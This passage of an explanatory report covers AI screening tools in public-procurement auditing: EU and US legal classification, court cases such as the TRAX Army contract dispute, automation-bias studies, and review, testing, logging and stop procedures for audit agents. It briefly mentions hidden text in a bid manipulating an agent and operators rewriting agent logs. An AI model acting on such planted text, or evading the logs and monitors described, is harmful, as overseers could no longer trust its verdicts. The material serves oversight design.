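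A referral to prosecutors mainly puts officials and managers at risk. They usually can't appeal against the referral and may not learn of it until investigators question them. From then on they have a suspect's rights, including access to the evidence, and the prosecution has to prove its case. A screening verdict could justify an investigation, but it is poor evidence of guilt, because a missing notice doesn't show that anyone took a bribe. Directive (EU) 2016/343 forbids public authorities to describe a suspect as guilty before a court has decided, so an agency that announces its system's successes has to word the announcement carefully.

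### Whether the AI Act treats screening as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The final Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, does not include procurement. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, classed procurement uses as minimal-risk when the Act was still a proposal. According to his *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that leaves them to voluntary codes of conduct, and the Act would stop member states from extending the high-risk duties to them.

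For an ordinary audit office such as Bulgaria's, a tool like ODIS is therefore almost certainly not high-risk. The classification is less clear for courts of accounts, some of which can fine officials. Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. A tool probably falls within that entry if it helps a court of accounts decide whether an official must pay, but probably not if it only picks contracts to audit.

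Annex III also covers some AI used by law enforcement, for example to assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. An audit tool doesn't seem to become high-risk merely because an auditor sends its output to a prosecutor, but it could come within the Act if investigators used it to weigh evidence.

Review bodies decide disputes, so they are closer to the entry on justice. But the Act doesn't define "judicial authority", and many review bodies are independent boards within the administration. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted the Tribunal Català de Contractes del Sector Públic, which hears complaints about the Lleida contracts, as a "court or tribunal" that may refer questions to the Court. Although that ruling concerned a different provision, it makes it harder to argue that such a body isn't judicial.

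A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. It would probably cover a program that extracts filing dates and fees for the Polish appeal chamber, but not one that drafts the chamber's judgments.

People have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk tool's role in a decision that has legal effects or affects them significantly, according to *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*. Many public bodies must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

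These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which would include a review body's assistant, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Sanchez-Graells doubts that challenges to individual awards can make up for light regulation. A faulty tool may affect many purchases before anyone notices, and by then undoing them may be impossible or too expensive. Some of the harm may be spread so widely that nobody entitled to sue has much reason to. He proposes an independent authority that would approve public bodies' tools in advance. His argument is about buyers, and it is persuasive for them because a buyer that assesses its own tool has an interest in the result.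 Extending the proposal to audit offices would be awkward, since a regulator that could veto an auditor's tools might weaken the auditor's independence.

### Scores about people and the SCHUFA judgment

Data-protection law limits automated decisions more directly, but only decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

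An office that has an official sign whatever the system recommends still risks breaching Article 22, because of the Court of Justice's ruling in Case C-634/21 (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the score properly, because the bank doesn't know how it is calculated and SCHUFA could say that the decision was the bank's.

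Suppose an integrity agency's system scores officials from 0 to 100 for conflicts of interest, and ministries suspend anyone above 80 without checking the records. The score could count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even though a minister signs the suspension. Romania's PREVENT 2.0 cases look different because inspectors investigated the links before the agency acted.

A law that authorises such a decision must include safeguards for the official. These would normally let the official give their own account, contest the result and have a person reconsider it. In Case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

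A company has none of these rights. The GDPR protects personal data, which is information about identifiable living people. It covers a sole trader, a company's director and the official who signed an award, but not the company or the hospital itself. If a buyer excluded a construction firm solely because of a collusion score, the firm would have to rely on procurement law, which requires the buyer to give reasons.

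*Challenges in AI Public Procurement* reports that Italy's procurement code gives companies the right to information and explanations about automated decisions, and requires people to oversee those decisions and be able to override them. These rules are aimed at the authorities that award contracts, so they may not help a company that an audit office has flagged.

### The American "high-impact" category

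In the US, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. An agency that uses AI this way must follow minimum risk-management practices and, according to Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, tell bidders about the tool in the tender documents.

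Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, considers it beyond doubt that AI used to evaluate bids is high-impact. It can lead evaluators to disqualify a bid or mark it down, which affects who gets the contract. In the civilian agencies' 2026 inventories, he found more than 50 AI uses related to procurement or administration, only one of them labelled high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs advertised automated compliance checks but did not label them high-impact, and it reported no independent review, ongoing monitoring or user training.

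An agency could argue that a tool that only summarises bids isn't a "principal basis" for any decision, because evaluators still read the bids and decide. Whether that is true depends on what the evaluators do, which an inventory entry can't show. The department's leaders made a similar defence of its chatbot for clinical use, comparing it to a search engine, and the department's inspector general called the analogy flawed.

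Screening after an award fits the category less well than bid evaluation does. In 2025, one in 28 ALICE alerts led to an audit, so an alert was hardly the principal basis for a decision. A system would fit better if auditors almost always adopted its verdicts.

### The White Sands contract

The Defense Department is exempt from the high-impact rules, so a dispute over a $449 million Army contract was decided under ordinary procurement law. Southwest Range Services beat TRAX International for the contract, which covers support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX first complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit institution, which also decides procurement protests. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation (W51EW7-25-R-A003)* (2026) lists the protest as denied. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing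 Award* (2026), part of the protest concerned an alleged conflict of interest on the winner's side, and TRAX failed to show that the Army had investigated it unreasonably.

GAO accepted that the Army had wrongly recorded a weakness in TRAX's bid, but called the error harmless. TRAX then sued in the US Court of Federal Claims. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) quotes TRAX as calling the weakness a "classic AI hallucination", with made-up references to its bid that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. TRAX argued that removing the weakness could have changed the result because Southwest's price was $29.4 million higher than TRAX's, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026).

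National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* explains that an Army analyst tested an AI platform called FAST TRACK on three of the actual bids, producing a report on each. The government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the reports and had found it unusable. Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the case record because officials had considered them, whether or not they had relied on them.

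After receiving the reports, the court found that passages in the Army's evaluation of the third bidder matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest had minimal overlap with the AI's text. The Army did make a mistake about TRAX's bid, but TRAX couldn't trace that or any other error to the AI. The court rejected the protest in a decision it publicly reissued on 22 September 2026, so the award stands.

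On 5 October the court ordered the government to provide more information about its declarations, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the same court had told four government lawyers to explain why they should not be sanctioned for misstatements about the Army's use of AI. This is almost certainly the same case. There seem to be no reports of an appeal so far.

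Before the ruling, the procurement lawyer Ira Rushing told Federal News Network that agencies would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The court instead expected TRAX to link the AI to an error. That is difficult for a company that can see the AI's reports only if it sues and the government admits they exist. Another contractor, Salient CRGT, made a similar allegation in an earlier protest and, according to Timm, dropped it for lack of evidence.

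A company may do better by challenging the missing explanation than by challenging the use of AI. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the same court blocked an Army order because the evaluators hadn't explained how the contents of the bids led to their ratings. An official who copied a model's conclusion without its reasons would be open to the same objection, even if the conclusion was right.

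### A bidder that relied on ChatGPT

The procurement tribunal of Lower Saxony, Germany, decided on 28 April 2025 who bears the risk when a bidder's model misses a mistake (VgK-14/2025). The case concerned a framework agreement for chatbots and voice bots. *ChatGPT instead of an expert?*, by von Rauch, recounts it on the website of Forgent AI, which sells tender software and so competes with ChatGPT for this work. The bidder used only ChatGPT to check the tender documents, and ChatGPT found nothing wrong. After losing, the bidder complained that the agreement lacked the binding maximum quantity that EU case law requires.

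German law gives bidders until the deadline for bids to raise errors they could have recognised in the tender documents, and ten days to raise errors they have actually noticed. Both limits appear in a 2026 notice on TED from a university in Hannover. The tribunal decided that a company experienced in procurement could have recognised the missing maximum, and it dismissed the main complaints as too late. The bidder argued that it had learned of the problem only when it consulted lawyers. The tribunal replied that if a company uses a language model instead of a lawyer, "errors made by that model are attributable to the company".

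Von Rauch recommends combining specialised software with an expert, and claims that such software finds relevant passages with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 50% to 70% for ChatGPT. The tribunal's decision, as she recounts it, doesn't support those figures, because the tribunal compared using a model with hiring a lawyer, not one model with another.

The tribunal didn't have to decide who is responsible for a public body's model, but similar reasoning would make it hard for a buyer to defend an unlawful direct award by saying that its software hadn't flagged it.

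American tribunals have received many filings with AI errors. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts 12 GAO protests that contained misused AI output, including one that cited nonexistent pages. GAO denied or dismissed all 12, but partly for other reasons, such as lateness, so the AI errors may not have decided the outcomes.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, shows what can happen when an authority treats an automated result as true until somebody disproves it. From 2015 to 2019 the government averaged welfare recipients' annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 of income in every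 fortnight, so they appear to have hidden income while on benefits.

The government then asked people to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and claimed money from many who couldn't. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021 a judge approving a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

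In procurement, some of the burden of proof already lies with the buyer. Under EU case law, an authority that skips a competition has to prove that it had grounds to, so asking the hospital to justify its direct award doesn't shift the burden. An agent would shift it if it searched under a town's name, found no award notice and left the town to prove that it had published one. The notice might be under the name of the company that handled the purchase. If the audit office recorded a breach because the town didn't reply in time, it would repeat Robodebt's mistake, using a failed search as proof where Robodebt used an average.

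## Human review and continued testing

The usual safeguard against mistakes like Robodebt's is to have an official decide each case, as Bulgaria's audit office plans to do with ODIS. This works only if the official notices when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

### How often people correct a wrong result

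Marking student work is somewhat like auditing, because teachers compare a record with a standard and their judgement affects somebody else. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers in each group that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had.

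When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the right mark on average, while those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. The difference was 14%, or 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference, but both groups ended up further from the right mark, averaging 1.8 to 1.9 points away.

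A false flag on a compliant award is like the harsh mark, and a missed breach is like the lenient one. By that analogy, auditors would be somewhat more likely to let a false flag stand if a machine raised it than if a person did, and they would leave many missed breaches uncorrected whether a machine or a person missed them. The analogy is loose, since each teacher marked only one exercise and no student's grade depended on it. But the teachers had the information they needed for the right answer in front of them, and auditors often don't.

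The extra deference to AI appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but an office shouldn't assume that the auditors most confident with technology will be its best reviewers.

Selecting or training reviewers may help them resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on identification tasks. On easy tasks where the AI gave wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. If auditors did as well as the cadets, they would still accept nearly 400 of the 4,750 false alarms that the invented system raises at its low threshold.

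The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. An auditor who can accept a flag with one click but must fill in a form to reject it has the same incentive to let errors stand.

Real auditors may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others recruited paid online workers to judge unfamiliar cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, so evidence from daily work is scarce.

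### When reviewers trust the system too little

Auditors can also dismiss good advice. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors received AI-supported advice from specialists. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills, which the researchers hoped would make them less defensive. An article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that auditors who discounted high-quality advice were less sceptical of a company's management and accepted more aggressive estimates. In procurement, an auditor might similarly dismiss a correct flag and accept the hospital's one-sentence explanation.

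Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions and their own information as independent evidence, although both presumably reflected the same images.

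For the same reason, an auditor who reads the same vague sentence as the agent and agrees with the agent adds little. It is much more useful for the auditor to read the hospital's internal report, which the agent may never have had.

### A review or only a signature

Human review can miss many errors when staff have little time, as a Los Angeles court shows. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Before the court grants one, staff must check the file against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case, though a file averages about 55 pages. The researchers re-examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted without using AI, and found that it should have refused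 4% of them, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement separately and highlights the relevant quote or table in the original file. They tested it with 66 law students, who had more time than court staff do. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains came on requirements that required a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. Of the published experiments, this is probably the closest to reviewing a flagged award, although court staff might use the assistant differently.

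Showing reviewers more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but important errors when they read a long record of an agent's steps. The steps gave useful context but could also give people an excuse to rely on the agent. The paper then introduces a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

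An audit office can partly tell from its own records whether reviewers are checking the agent's flags. At a precision of 46%, more than half of the flags are wrong, so an auditor who accepts 95 out of 100, spends two minutes on each and never opens the source document is probably signing off without assessing them. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that she is careful either, since she may be rejecting flags just to clear her queue.

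### A review procedure for flagged awards

The procedure below combines features of these systems with the legal right to be heard.

1. The auditor sees the rule, the passages that the system relied on, and a list of the evidence it didn't have. The system hides its verdict at this stage.
2. The auditor records a provisional answer: breach, no breach or not enough evidence. Only then does the system display its verdict.
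3. The auditor accepts or rejects the verdict and writes a reason either way. To accept a breach, the auditor has to name the document that proves it.
4. The auditor sends the evidence to the contracting authority and asks for its explanation. If the authority doesn't reply, the auditor has to look for other evidence.
5. A second person checks any case that could lead to repayment, exclusion, a referral to prosecutors or the loss of a contract. This person starts from the documents, without seeing the first auditor's conclusion.
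6. A named auditor signs the finding or closes the case.

Suppose the system uses the date of the hospital's award decision as the conclusion date, counts 55 days and reports a late notice. In step 1 the auditor reads that the 30 days run from the conclusion of the contract. She sees the highlighted date next to the rule, under the heading "Date of award decision", and a note that the system hasn't opened the signed contract. She records "not enough evidence", opens the contract and finds that the conclusion date is 3 March.

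When the verdict appears, she rejects it and gives the reason as "decision date used instead of conclusion date". The office can then search for other awards where the system recorded the same date for both events. If she had seen "55 days, breach" first, she might have checked the subtraction, found it correct and signed. If she had overlooked the heading, the hospital could still have corrected the mistake in step 4 by sending the contract.

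The late notice wouldn't need a second reviewer, but the direct award might, because a finding against it could cause the hospital to lose its EU funding. The second reviewer would read the hospital's market research and decide independently whether other companies could have maintained the software.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure. Worledge and colleagues' results support the use of highlighted passages, but there are no published accuracy figures for asking auditors for their view first, as AssertIA does. An office that adopts the procedure should measure how many false flags and correct flags its reviewers reject.

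Breaches missed in review also add to those missed in screening. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that human review leads to the correction of 80% of the real errors it covers. If auditors likewise confirmed 80% of the 4,000 breaches that the invented system flags, the office would confirm 3,200 of the 5,000 breaches, or 64%.

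### Trials before use

An office should test a system on closed cases before relying on it, and compare the results with what auditors found. The cases should include awards that auditors examined in full and cleared, because a set of only breaches can't reveal false alarms. Even a perfect result on a small set is weak evidence. If the system raises no false alarms on 150 clean awards, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would mean 1,900 false alarms among 95,000 compliant awards. If it raises none on 600 clean awards, that upper limit falls to about 0.5%.

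Published audit reports may be in a model's training data, so the model could repeat the outcome of an old case without analysing it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) avoids this problem by using company filings that are newer than its models' training data. It also has a useful test for reviewers. Each draft contains either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or two swapped digits, and the experimenter counts how often the reviewer looks up the source.

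The reviewer in that experiment was a language model, but an office could run the same test on its auditors. It might give each auditor 40 verdicts, ten of which use the wrong date, and record whether the auditor opens each contract. The office would have to remove the planted errors before it sent any town a letter based on them.

A public body can't simply use a published benchmark instead. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 papers for a benchmark that met six criteria. The tasks should be connected, because later steps in real work depend on earlier ones, and they should be realistic and specific to the public sector. The results should cover performance, cost and fairness.

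Researchers found 518 benchmarks for agents, of which 308 were realistic. Of those 308, 94 also used connected tasks, and eight of the 94 were specific to the public sector. These eight covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, and none reported both cost and fairness.

A language model did most of the labelling, and it wasn't always reliable. Among papers that people also labelled, it classed 27% as using connected tasks, while people classed only 9% that way. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark, because the model generally applied the criteria more loosely than people did. But it applied the public-sector criterion more strictly, accepting 15% of papers where people accepted 24%, so there may be more than eight. The result of zero is more reliable, because the model found only one benchmark of any kind that reported both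 cost and fairness.

A benchmark that misses some of the criteria can still be informative. The criteria also need adapting for procurement. Rystrøm and colleagues, for example, define fairness as equal treatment across characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. For award screening, comparing false-alarm rates for small and large authorities would be more useful.

### Checks while the system is running

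Even careful reviewers can't correct a breach the agent missed if the award never reaches them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point using an exploratory experiment that covered one task and one model and didn't test reviewers. An office therefore has to examine some unflagged awards, chosen at random so that it doesn't look only where it already expects problems.

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 91,250 unflagged awards are in breach. A random sample of 500 would contain about five of these. If the office found five, it could conclude only that it had missed between about 300 and 2,100 breaches in total. A sample of 2,000 containing 22 breaches would narrow the range to roughly 630 to 1,520.

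The office can also run the agent several times on the same awards to check whether its verdicts are stable. If it runs 200 awards five times each and 12 are flagged in some runs but not in others, it can send those 12 to a person with a warning that the verdict is unstable. *Beyond accuracy* recommends comparing repeats run in the same period with nothing changed between them, and fixing the exact model version, because a model update could otherwise look like random variation. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as with the hospital's misread date.

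The office should repeat its trials whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search tool. It may have to change models because it loses access to one, as Kozachek and Srivastava did partway through their experiments. Running the old and new versions on the same cases before switching lets the office see which verdicts differ.

The law also changes, so the test set should include orders from before and after each change, such as the town's €218,000 laptop order dated both before and after the threshold fell in January 2026. If the EU adopts its proposed procurement regulation, specialists will have to review much of the answer key.

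The office should publish its error rates for each rule, with the number of awards tested and the model version. Reviewers also need these figures. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people warned about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of people who weren't warned. Both groups gave similar estimates of how common the errors were, and people who notice an error may not correct it, so a warning can only be a small part of the solution.

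### Access, logs and the power to stop

Willig and Schreyer (2026), in *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, recommend limiting an audit agent to the access it needs and a list of approved tools. Both work at the Swiss Federal Audit Office, which has begun experimenting with agents. They would start with a single tool, such as a document search, and add others as staff learn how well the agent uses it.

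A screening agent needs to read award records but not to change them or send emails. Read-only access also limits the damage that hidden text in a bid could do. The log should contain every search the agent ran, every file it opened, the passages it used, the versions of the model and the rules, and the reviewer's decision. Willig and Schreyer also want someone independent to review these logs.

Public bodies may find it harder to keep supervising an agent than to approve one. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, security and accessibility could veto a project. These units stepped in at particular points, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and generally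 didn't keep supervising after they gave approval.

Only one of the six officials mentioned a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Some said staff reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance units. The sample is small. All six had also taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so other agencies may be even less prepared.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that an agent acts too often for a distant unit to approve each step. They would give much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agent and keep some central supervision. In an audit office, the auditors would report wrong dates and missing files, while a central team would run the random samples and compare error rates across departments. But the people who would take on these extra duties are already overworked, as the interviews also suggest.

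The office should also name in advance an official who can stop the system after its approval, and agree on what would trigger a stop, such as a false-alarm rate above 8% in a monthly sample. The office needs another way to choose cases if the system is stopped, perhaps by returning to fixed rules and random selection. Otherwise, the official will be reluctant to switch it off.

### Grading an auditor's independence

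An office may pay an outside firm to test its agent, but the firm can have the same weaknesses as the agent. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The table gives the two ends of each scale.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The operators review their own system | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
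| What do the two systems share? | The same model family, tools and hosting | No AI component; the data come by separate routes |
| Who could alter the evidence? | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Nobody could alter or invent a record undetected, short of breaking the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If the outside firm uses the same model family as the office's agent and relies on the model provider's logs, it might score 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, for an overall grade of 0. The same scales apply when an agent is the auditor, so a model that checks invoices written by its own model family also scores 0 for shared components. An agent that screens a justification written with the same model could score 0 for the same reason.

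Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the protocol with an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records. They calculate how many of the faults that this agent misses an audit would find and report:

share found and reported = chance of reporting a fault × chance of catching it × evidence available (0 or 1)

In one set-up, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of the faults it learns of, so it reports 5.9% of the missed faults. For two of the four types of fault, including an operator who rewrites the log, the team reports none because the provider's logs contain no usable evidence.

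These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements. Other plausible assumptions give values from 2.0% to 15.7% in place of the 5.9%. The overall grade can also be misleading. In the model, one arrangement that fails the proposed minimum for high-risk systems finds 51.6% of faults in its worst category, more than the 45.8% found by an arrangement that just meets the minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the minimums as placeholders. The three questions are useful for drafting a contract with an outside tester, but an office shouldn't choose a tester by the grade alone.

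The protocol also distinguishes a record's authenticity from its coverage. A log may show that an agent searched a register, but the search may have stopped halfway. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require each important record to state whether the agent finished reading, what it covered and what it left out. This would help with missing award notices, because an auditor could see whether the agent had searched under the name of the company that handled the purchase.

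Whatever the grades, a named person signs the opinion and must have the authority to withhold it.

### Whether clear breaches should trigger automatic notices

A program could write to a buyer about a late or missing award notice without an auditor reading the letter first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and deals with exceptions. With automatic letters, the auditor would move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

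Supporters of automatic letters can point out that an auditor adds little when the check only involves subtracting one date from another. Code treats every buyer alike, and few offices can spare an auditor for a notice that is two days late, so without automatic letters most such breaches would have no consequence. A prompt letter might also get a missing notice published while a rival could still challenge the award. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI help. Lithuania already bans payment under unpublished contracts, which is a stronger measure than a letter.

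An agent may misread dates. In the Polish appeals, GPT-4.1 extracted 97% of starting dates correctly. Suppose a program with the same accuracy checks 10,000 award notices, of which 400 are late, and half of its errors change whether a notice counts as late. If it wrote to every buyer whose notice appeared late, it would send about 390 letters to late buyers and 140 to buyers that had complied, so more than a quarter of the letters would be wrong.

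An office can avoid most of these errors by using only dates that buyers entered in the official form and sending anything a model extracted to an auditor. A buyer may still have entered the wrong date, but then the letter would prompt it to correct the public record. A letter worded "Our records show 44 days; please confirm or correct the dates" also does much less harm than one that announces a breach.

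Those who want every verdict to remain advisory argue that a public body should have a person who can explain and defend each accusation. They can also argue that an office that starts with binding verdicts on late notices will be tempted to extend them to split purchases, and later to penalties. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments with 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens, in which human discretion made automated decisions seem more legitimate to both groups. The public may also hold the office responsible whether a person or an agent wrote the accusation. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who didn't hold public bodies to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had.

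Calling a verdict advisory doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. An auditor who approves a hundred date checks a day will soon sign them without reading them, and the buyer will wrongly believe that a person has considered its case. It is more honest to send an automatic letter that says a program sent it. The Finnish experiments also concerned child protection, where the stakes are much higher than for a late notice, and they measured how legitimate a decision seemed, not whether it was right.

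Sending letters automatically is well justified if they contain only questions about dates in official records. An automatic finding is much harder to justify, because the buyer may have an explanation that isn't in the data. An auditor should therefore read the replies and decide what to do when none arrives. The office should check a random sample of letters each month. It should also keep unanswered letters out of any public ranking of late buyers, since readers would mistake the ranking for a list of findings.
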